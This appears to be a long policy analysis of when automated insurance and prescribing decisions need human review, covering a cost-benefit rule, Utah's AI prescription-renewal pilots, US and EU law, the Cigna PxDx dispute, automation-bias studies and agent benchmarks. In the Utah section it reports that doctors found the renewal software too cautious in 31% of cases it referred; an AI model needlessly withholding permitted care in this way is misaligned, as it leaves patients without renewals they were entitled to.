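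The premise about reviewers is the weakest. A reviewer needs time, the authority to change the decision, and information that the software lacked or misread. In the example of the woman with the broken hip, the plan's reviewer saw only the summary that had dropped the words "before the fall", so he could have read it for an hour without finding the mistake.

A plan deciding whether to pay for human review weighs its own cost against harm that patients suffer. If it counts only its own money, as CVS did when it tested automatic approvals, it has little reason to pay for checks that protect patients. This is the main reason to require those checks by law.

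Some people would reject the weighing altogether and say that anyone refused care is owed a decision by a person who can answer for it, even if software makes fewer mistakes. That view is reasonable for refusals, but it gives little guidance on approvals or bills, where hardly anyone minds that software made the decision.

### A rule for deciding

The argument can be written as a rule. Review a decision before release if

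p × d × L > C + W + F.

- p is the chance that the decision is wrong.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error.
- L is the residual loss if nobody catches it.
- C is the cost of the review.
- W is the loss from waiting for it.
- F is the expected loss from correct decisions that the reviewer changes.

Suppose, for illustration, that one decision in 20 is wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. A review costs $60, the wait costs $100 and F is $20, so the total cost is $180 per case. If a wrong decision leaves a loss of $8,000, review prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $8,000 = $240 per case, so it is justified. If the loss is $2,000, review prevents only $60 per case and is not justified. Review breaks even when the loss is $6,000.

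F is easy to overlook. It is about $20 if the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions and each wrong change costs someone $2,100.

The break-even loss depends heavily on how often the software is wrong and how good the reviewer is. With the total cost fixed at $180, review is worthwhile only if the residual loss exceeds the figure shown.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Reviewer catches 30% | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 90% |
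|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 20% | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |

The rule compares prior review with no review at all. Often someone will read the case anyway, and the choice is between reading it before release and reading it a few days later. The cost of the review is then the same either way, and so is most of F. Prior review is better if

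p × d × G > W,

where G is the lasting harm that a wrong decision does between its release and the later review. With the same figures, G has to exceed about $3,300. If a notice ends a patient's therapy on Friday and the reviewer reads the file on Monday, G includes any fall at home over the weekend. If software renews tablets that a patient has taken safely for years, three more days of them will usually do no harm.

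### Where the rule fails

Organisations seldom know p. For the nursing facility denials of June 2024, the appeal figures were consistent with any value from about 17.5% to 95%. The uncertainty matters less here because even at 17.5% the break-even loss is about $1,700, and most patients who go without weeks of needed therapy probably lose more than that. Clinicians had presumably reviewed most of those denials already, so unreviewed ones would probably be wrong more often.

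Appeals don't give even a range of estimates for approvals, because patients rarely appeal when they get what they asked for. An organisation can estimate p only by having people review a random sample of cases, including approvals. The sample has to be large, because the true error rate could still be about 1% even if reviewers find no errors in 300 cases.

The rule also treats each case separately, although software often repeats one mistake in thousands of cases. Suppose a state is about to use a new eligibility rule to end Medicaid coverage for 10,000 families. There is a 5% chance that the eligibility rule is faulty, and if it is, every family loses $2,000. Reviewing each family's case would cost $1.8 million and, with a 60% chance of finding the fault, prevent an expected loss of $600,000. Testing the eligibility rule once, with the same chance of finding the fault, would prevent the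 same expected loss for $50,000. For errors of this kind, people should examine the software before anyone uses it. Case-by-case review may have less than a 60% chance of success, because a reviewer who accepts the faulty rule in one file will probably accept it in the next.

Reviewers' time is also limited. Reviewing one kind of case might yield a net benefit of $60 in ten minutes, and reviewing another might yield $200 in an hour. Both pass the test, but an organisation short of reviewers should start with the first, which yields $360 an hour.

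Money is also a poor measure of some losses. An 82-year-old who can no longer climb her stairs has lost no wages, so a calculation based on earnings would put her loss near zero. A $2,000 bill that merely annoys one family can use up another's rent money. A plan may find it easier to start from the break-even loss, here $6,000, than to put a price on the woman's mobility. It can then ask whether anyone would seriously consider losing the use of her stairs a smaller loss than that.

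### Six kinds of decision

| Decision | What may remain if it is wrong | Cost of waiting for a reviewer | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or ending care | Lost recovery or injury | A later appeal, or a few more days of paid care | Before release |
| Approving care | Usually money, but sometimes a needless operation | Care starts later | By sample, with prior review of a few operations |
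| Urgent request | Serious injury or death | Possibly the same | Approve at once, and keep a reviewer on call for refusals |
| Bill | Usually little | Later payment | Test the software, then check samples |
| Prescription renewal | Depends on the drug | Missed doses | Before release at first, then according to the drug |
| Report to a regulator | Little, or a closed clinic | A danger or a fraud continues | Depends on what the regulator does next |

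The case for prior review is strongest for refusals, because they can do lasting harm and waiting for review does comparatively little. Even with a first refusal, the patient only waits a little longer to appeal, and she would not have received the care that day anyway.

When a request is urgent, waiting for a reviewer can do as much harm as a wrong decision, so approvals should go out immediately. A doctor still needs to review any refusal, and the plan has to have one available at night and on weekends. If no doctor is available, approving the first day or two of care is safer than letting software refuse it.

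A wrong bill is usually easy to correct. If it leaves $200 of extra paperwork, a review that prevents 3% of that cost saves $6. The exceptions are bills large enough to close a small provider, such as the $7.9 million demand to Family Rehabilitation. A person should check those first, starting with the sampled claims, because the contractor extrapolated from them and so multiplied any mistake they contained.

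Whether a report to a regulator needs human review first depends on how the regulator responds to it. A hospital can report a suspected side effect to the FDA right away and correct the report later, since a delay could hide a real danger. A payment suspension harms the provider at once, so someone at CMS should read the provider's records before agreeing with the software. The required consultation with the inspector general helps only if the person consulted looks at more than the software's score. A week's delay would let a sham hospice collect another week's payments, a real but limited loss.

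### Approvals

It is harder to decide which approvals need human review. Most laws on prior authorisation let software approve care on its own, and insurers widely use it this way. CVS's software approved most requests for surgery and other procedures but few for facility stays. If reversibility were the only consideration, surgery would need human review more than facility stays would, because a patient can leave a nursing facility she did not need, but a surgeon cannot put back a disc he has removed from her spine.

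The usual defence of reviewing refusals but not approvals is that an approval only permits an operation. The surgeon still has to recommend it and the patient has to consent, and either can change their mind. A reviewer who has never met the patient adds little to these checks. The surgeon and patient can't check a refusal in the same way, because most patients cannot pay for surgery themselves.

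This defence assumes that the surgeon and the patient are good checks. Payers introduced prior authorisation partly because they doubted this, since surgeons earn money by operating and most patients trust their surgeon. A wrong approval is also less likely to be discovered than a wrong refusal, because a patient who is refused surgery can appeal, while a patient who has had a needless back operation may believe that it helped.

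Suppose that 2% of automatic approvals for a spinal operation are wrong, that a reviewer would catch 30% of these, and that a needless operation leaves a loss of $50,000. Review then prevents an average loss of $300 per case, well above the earlier cost of $180. But the reviewer's mistakes are more serious here, because they deny surgery to people who need it. If she wrongly refuses 2% of the good requests, at a loss of $10,000 each, F rises from $20 to $196 and the total cost rises to $356, which is more than the $300 that review saves.

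The value of review depends largely on what the reviewer is allowed to do. If she can only telephone the surgeon or offer the patient a second opinion, she will rarely block an operation that someone needs, so F falls back towards $20, but she will also stop fewer needless operations. If she stops 20% of them, review prevents a loss of $200 per case, still slightly more than the review costs.

Prior review makes sense for a short list of planned operations that are permanent and risky and that patients can safely wait a few days for. The reviewer should be able to question an operation but not refuse it. For scans and physiotherapy, automatic approval with checks on a random sample should be enough.

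### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether human review can be strict at first and then loosened as evidence builds up. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there. State and federal laws do not normally allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

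The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks her about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

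Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced in October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan exercises for pelvic floor disorders, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne creams and gels, including to people who have never used them. All three pilots start with review by a clinician. Nolla's stages, described in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), resemble Doctronic's.

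| Doctor's review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| After release, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| After release, a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% each month |

Doctronic has been slow to leave the first stage. In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal it proposed, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement was for 12 months, and the state could extend it once, by up to a year.

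Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. One of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, so the second doctor accepted about six of every nine renewals that the first had held up. If the second doctors were right, the first doctors delayed patients whose renewals were fine, and F stands for the harm of such delays.

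The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it too cautious in 31% of them. The state's AI office said it was not rushing to make the software less cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

These figures probably understate p. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that she had fainted the week before, the software and the doctor would both have approved the renewal. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the state office examined whether to require access to the patient's ordinary medical record.

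In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the whole pilot, which it had learned of only after the launch. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. That reason justifies the first stage of the pilot but not the later ones.

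The better justification is that most wrong renewals do little harm in a few days. The patient is already taking the drug, and a doctor who reads the case soon after release can call her and cancel the rest of a 90-day supply. Waiting for approval can do more harm if she runs out, because some drugs on the list, such as the beta blocker propranolol, are dangerous to stop suddenly.

This reasoning does not fit every drug. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the version in the agreement includes both folic acid and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a fatal one in people who have had a heart attack. If a patient has had a heart attack since her last prescription, taking flecainide for even a few days is a serious risk. The agreement bases each move to the next stage on the number of patients, regardless of which drugs they take. With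 250 patients and 191 drugs, doctors would review, on average, little more than one patient per drug before release. It would make more sense to keep prior review for drugs like flecainide and end it early for vitamins. HealthDay reports that Utah has since dropped two drugs from the list.

The state also requires consistent safety before Doctronic can move on, but the agreement sets no pass mark. Under Nolla's agreement, the software must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and must never miss a "hard stop", a patient who is not eligible for the drug and has to see a doctor. Doctronic's 91% would fall below that 95% threshold, but its 97% would meet it.

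Requiring the software never to miss a hard stop is a limited test because few patients will have one. If ten of Nolla's first 100 patients are ineligible, software that misses one in five ineligible patients would still have about an 11% chance of catching all ten. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but the same test would be too weak for heart drugs.

After about three months, the state office had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its status page, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefit. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation and noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens,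 2026) reports that the state has since begun an independent review and that the newer pilots have outside evaluators. The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but someone harmed by a renewal might first have to argue that the disclaimer is invalid.

### American law

American laws on human review in insurance are mostly about refusals. A Medicare Advantage plan that expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary must first have a physician or another suitable professional review the case (42 CFR 422.566). CMS guidance from February 2024 lets plans use algorithms to help with the decision if it is based on the individual patient's circumstances. A prediction of how long a patient will need a nursing facility cannot by itself justify ending her coverage.

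| Law | Decisions covered | When a person must be involved | Does reversibility matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Refusals on medical necessity | Before release | No |
| Medicaid managed care rules | Refusals of services | Before release | No |
| Federal law on employer plans | Refused claims | On appeal | No |
| California SB 1120 | Refusals, delays and changes on medical necessity | Before release | No |
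| Arizona HB 2175 | Refusals on medical necessity, before or after care | Before release | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, or afterwards on request where an exception applies | Only indirectly |
| EU AI Act | Uses of AI that the act calls high-risk | While the system is in use | Yes, in adding uses to the high-risk list |

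According to KFF, Medicaid rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to refuse a service, but do not mention AI. Private employers' plans must give claims a "full and fair" review, and nobody has yet established what that means for AI. If a patient appeals a refusal that was based on medical judgement, the plan must consult a health professional, but the refusal has already taken effect by then.

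California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. The law applies to reviews before, during and after care. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal on these grounds individually, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Illinois also requires a clinician, not an automated process alone, to make the decision to refuse care on these grounds.

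None of these laws distinguishes refusals that can be undone from those that can't, so the same rules apply to a refused cataract operation and a refused cancer drug. By singling out medical refusals, the laws cover many of the decisions that leave the largest losses, but they miss refusals on administrative grounds, which can also leave a patient without her drug.

Some states also require checks on the software. California insurers must periodically review how their tools perform, and Texas can inspect an insurer's automated system at any time. These checks are better suited to catching repeated errors than a doctor reading one file at a time.

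State laws generally do not protect workers whose employer pays for their care directly, which is how most employer coverage works. KFF adds that the Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, while leaving general consumer protection in place. It is unclear whether a law like California's would count as a burdensome AI law or as general consumer protection. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical refusals. An override would not end that pledge, but the pledge is voluntary.

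### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article does not limit this right to refusals, so it could in principle cover the automatic approval of an operation.

Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. A decision that uses health data also needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in, but only after the software has decided. Britain loosened its version of the article in 2025 but kept restrictions on significant decisions that use health data.

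In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a human has to contribute to a decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the woman could not get an explanation from the one company that knew how the score worked.

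The ruling is about credit, but its reasoning fits health care closely. Suppose a contractor predicts that a patient will need 16.6 days in a nursing facility, and a European insurer's staff, who nearly always follow such predictions, end her coverage on day 17. Under *SCHUFA*, the contractor's prediction could count as the decision, even though an employee signed the letter. In the United States, that signature would largely satisfy most of the laws on human review, though the 2024 Medicare guidance and Arizona's law both limit how far the person signing may rely on software. The Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong, so an insurer whose staff depart from the prediction in one case in five cannot be sure whether the prediction would count as the decision.

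Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to competent people. The act does not generally require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers software for emergency triage, software for pricing health insurance, and software that public authorities use to decide who can receive health care services. It does not clearly cover software that a private insurer uses to refuse claims. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

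The act is the only one of these laws to mention reversibility as a reason for stricter treatment. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must consider under Article 7 how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, and it must not count harm to health as easily reversible. This is close to the reasoning behind the review rule, although it applies to whole categories of software rather than to decisions about individual patients.

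None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. A medical director in Arizona must exercise independent judgement on every refusal, but an insurer could still give her 200 files to review in one morning.

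## How well human reviewers catch wrong decisions

A medical director with four hours to review 200 files has 72 seconds for each. If she signs all 200 decisions, the insurer's records will show that a doctor reviewed every one, but not whether she could have caught a mistake.

### What a reviewer needs

Human review is effective if the reviewer sees the evidence, has time to consider it, has the authority to change the result, and acts before anyone relies on it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two colleagues that gives a similar list but also includes knowledge of the system. This knowledge is useful because a reviewer who knows that a summarising tool often drops dates will look for them in the original notes.

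A reviewer can sign a decision even when one of these conditions isn't met. The reviewer who ended coverage for the woman with the broken hip never saw her therapist's note. Even an excellent review can come too late, and when a doctor reverses a refusal that has already taken effect, the review is still recorded as a success.

Authority is harder to judge from outside, because a reviewer can have it on paper and seldom use it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may have needless treatment. Overriding it is much more trouble for her than agreeing, because she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she may be held responsible if the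 tool turns out to be right. A health plan's reviewer is in a similar position if her manager asks her to explain every departure from the software's prediction.

### Cigna's PxDx system

The best-known dispute about reviewers' time concerns the American insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks claims for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments after the patient has had them. The software applies a fixed rule, comparing the codes on each claim with Cigna's list of the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure necessary. Cigna pays if the codes match the list and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims.

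In 2023 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed.

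Processing claims in batches made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse cheap ones. According to former executives, an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of these tests, so Cigna had previously paid for them. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. An ordinary review could easily have cost more than that, so the saving depended on doctors not reading the files.

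Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. His own doctor had ordered the test for his bone pain, and it found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer read his medical record and ruled for him seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had apparently looked at the records too, so reviewers can make poor decisions even when they check a patient's records.

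Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) said that its PxDx system speeds up payment and uses software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", a claim it has since repeated in court. The system covers about 50 services, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's). Cigna also points out that a provider can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company as saying that nobody is denied care, because the review follows treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra.

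A wrong PxDx refusal usually leaves the patient with a bill, which is much easier to put right than a lost month of therapy. But someone has to contest the bill first, and Cigna itself estimated that 95% of patients would not appeal. Whether the software is called an "algorithm" matters less. It is one in the ordinary sense, since it compares two codes by a written rule, but a refusal would need a doctor's judgement either way.

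Two Cigna members sued in July 2023, and the case later had six named plaintiffs. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) decided which of their claims could continue. At that stage a judge must generally assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Judge Dale Drozd made no finding about the 1.2 seconds or about whether doctors opened the files. He dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified specific enough plan terms entitling them to payment.

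The judge's one finding of fact favoured Cigna. He found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter and that these three had no such letter. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this.

Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the other plaintiffs could proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and California's unfair competition law. They alleged that their plans promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna replied that one did. The judge held that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm make the decision even if a medical director "pushes the button".

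| Point | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim on average | Internal documents that ProPublica reviewed | Reported and alleged; no court finding |
| Doctors signed without opening files | Former employees | Cigna disputes it; no court finding |
| PxDx did not handle three plaintiffs' claims | A Cigna medical officer's statement | The judge found this |
| Pushing a button does not satisfy the plan | The plan's wording | The judge ruled this before any trial |

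By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of three million people. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

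### Experiments on automation bias

A doctor who opens every file may still agree with the software too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 supplied ratings in the main set wrong.

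| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time. They could see the image, so lack of evidence does not explain the result. The study had no readings without a suggestion, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Wrong suggestions were also much more common than a hospital would accept from a real product, and radiologists who saw an error only once a month might be less alert to it.

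*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

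Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the altered set scored 73.3%. The altered set included three cases where the advice was sound. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, it scored only about 62% on the others, a drop of 23 points. The sample was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from meeting a patient. But the doctors had training, more than 12 minutes per case, and no obligation to use the advice.

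Neither experiment involved an insurer's reviewers. Unlike these doctors, those reviewers don't meet the patient, and they work for the company that has to pay if they overrule a refusal. Both differences would probably make them less likely to overrule one, though an insurer could offset the second by rewarding accuracy.

### Is human review only symbolic?

Results like these have led some doctors and lawyers to doubt human review altogether. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* on 6 June, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human review works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They say clinicians often lack the time and institutional support to question software output, so they approve it after a cursory look.

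They also argue that a single reviewer cannot see some harms. Suppose a tool works well for women on average and for Black patients on average but fails Black women. A doctor who sees a few of its outputs each day would take each failure for an isolated mistake. The pattern appears only when someone compares results across thousands of patients. They therefore want communities to be able to suspend harmful systems, and liability to fall on the organisations that build and use the tools instead of on individual clinicians.

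Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that relying on a clinician to catch errors shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians checking each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

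The argument about patterns is convincing, but "symbolic" is too strong a word for review as a whole. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and a reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, like the least experienced radiologists, she spares ten patients a wrong refusal. If she catches 45%, she spares 22 or 23. At such rates the review rule would justify checking decisions only where an error does serious harm, but wrongly refusing care often does.

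The broadest evidence on when review helps comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were better than the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

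That fits van Terheyden's appeal. The independent reviewer had his medical record, while PxDx used only two codes, so the reviewer was better able to judge his case.

One serious argument against human review is that AI systems alone can outperform people who use them on complex medical reasoning tasks, as the opinion piece *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) points out. If software became that good at deciding coverage, reviewers would do more harm by changing correct decisions than good by catching wrong ones. The piece acknowledges that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. Diagnostic puzzles also don't test whether an agent can find the right policy, fill in forms and negotiate with people, which authorisation work requires.

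### Are AI agents reliable enough to need less review?

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026; also written CHI-Bench) tests this kind of work with 75 tasks, all set in a simulation of 20 health care applications. In some, the agent works for a hospital and requests authorisation. In others, it works for a payer and reviews a request (American insurers call this utilisation management). The rest are care management tasks, in which a nurse contacts and assesses a patient who needs continuing support, then writes a care plan. A handbook of 1,290 documents contains the policies and procedures. A person needs 21 steps on average to finish a task.

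Once the agent submits a step or passes a case on, it cannot edit or repeat that step. A task counts as complete only if the result passes both an automatic check of the records and a panel of votes from a language model. Chen and colleagues tried 30 combinations of models and supporting software, with three attempts at each task.

The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of tasks. No combination reached 20% when all three attempts at a task had to succeed. When agents had to work through all the tasks in a single session, the success rate fell to 3.8%. This matters to a hospital that wants an agent to work through a queue all day, though starting a new session for each case might avoid much of the problem.

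The results by type of work suggest different kinds of review. These are the scores of the best combination.

| Work | Average success | Succeeded at least once in three attempts | Succeeded all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting authorisation | 18.7% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Reviewing requests for a payer | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Care management | 24.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |

When the agent reviewed requests for a payer, it nearly always either passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. A hospital or insurer can find such consistent failures by testing the software before using it. In care management, the agent completed almost half the tasks at least once but only 4% every time. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, about 56% of tasks would succeed at least once and 1% every time, so the actual results look largely random. Testing in advance gives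 much less protection against these erratic failures, so a person would have to check each case.

Scores have risen since May. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, a September study from Purdue University, Johnson and Naimi (2026) gave newer models extra written procedures. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 37.3% of the 75 tasks, a result they submitted to the test's public ranking. Claude Opus 5 then completed 41 tasks (54.7%) in a run they did not submit. It succeeded on 72% of authorisation requests, 56% of care-management tasks and 36% of a payer's reviews.

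The 54.7% comes from one attempt per task, so it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same cases. With only 75 tasks, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. Johnson and Naimi call their findings exploratory.

For authorisation requests and payer reviews, the added procedures included a description of what a finished case should contain. The description drew on that case's policy and on published standards, but not on the hidden answers. If people had to write or check one for every real case, that work would use up some of the time saved on review.

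Johnson and Naimi also report that Opus 4.8 scored 68% on authorisation requests with a single attempt, and 84% with a method that runs each task five times and selects among the answers. A hospital could use this method, but only if it ran all five attempts before submitting anything.

None of these scores measures harm, because a failed task counts the same whether it is a wrongful refusal or a missing line in a care plan. Chen and colleagues chose 75 long and varied tasks from an initial 523, so a routine request for a scan is probably easier than the simulated cases. The simulation is stricter than real life in that a hospital can't replace a mistaken claim, but more lenient in that no patient acts on the result before someone finds the error.

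An agent that fails nearly half of such cases should not submit them unsupervised. The scores support less review only for narrower tasks where the agent succeeds consistently, and an organisation would have to establish that consistency by testing the agent on its own cases.

### Ways to improve review

Adding approval steps is the simplest remedy, but it may make review worse by giving each reviewer more to approve. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often their rules would have paused an agent for approval, but a pause helps only if the reviewer spots the problem. Four other remedies are meant to help reviewers do that.

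| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample of automatic approvals | Nobody appeals a wrong approval | It finds errors after release |
| Hide the software's suggestion at first | Reviewers defer to it | They also ignore good advice |
| Limit each reviewer's caseload | Too little time per file | Cost |
| Track how often reviewers disagree | Reviewers who sign everything | The number is hard to interpret |

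Stacie Sutter of Ensemble, the billing company, told TechTarget that doctors used to check random samples of automatically approved requests but now spend their time on the cases that software sets aside. She gave no figures, and insurers may do more checking than she knows. The best evidence for sampling comes from refusals. The inspector general reviewed a random sample of them and found mistakes whether or not anyone had appealed. Reviewers who sample approvals need the original records, not just the software's summary.

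Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Hiding the AI's suggestion at first therefore makes most sense where wrongly accepting it does more harm than wrongly rejecting it, as with a suggestion to refuse urgent care.

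In prior authorisation, it may be impossible to hide the software's suggestion completely. If software approves the easy requests and sends the rest to a doctor, she knows before opening a file that it failed the automatic check. An insurer could address this by mixing in requests that the software would have approved, without telling her which they are. She would then have less reason to treat every file as suspect, and the insurer would also get its random sample of approvals. This would delay decisions for the patients whose requests it holds back, so the insurer should leave out urgent ones.

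**Caseload.** The evidence for limiting reviewers' caseloads is indirect. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice. Proper review requires more time, but more time will not cure automation bias. It is also expensive. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 refusals would take 25,000 hours, and Cigna would have needed about 75 doctors working on nothing else to finish in two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors and would not be efficient. An insurer that finds the cost too high can instead pay low-cost claims without reviewing them, as Cigna used to.

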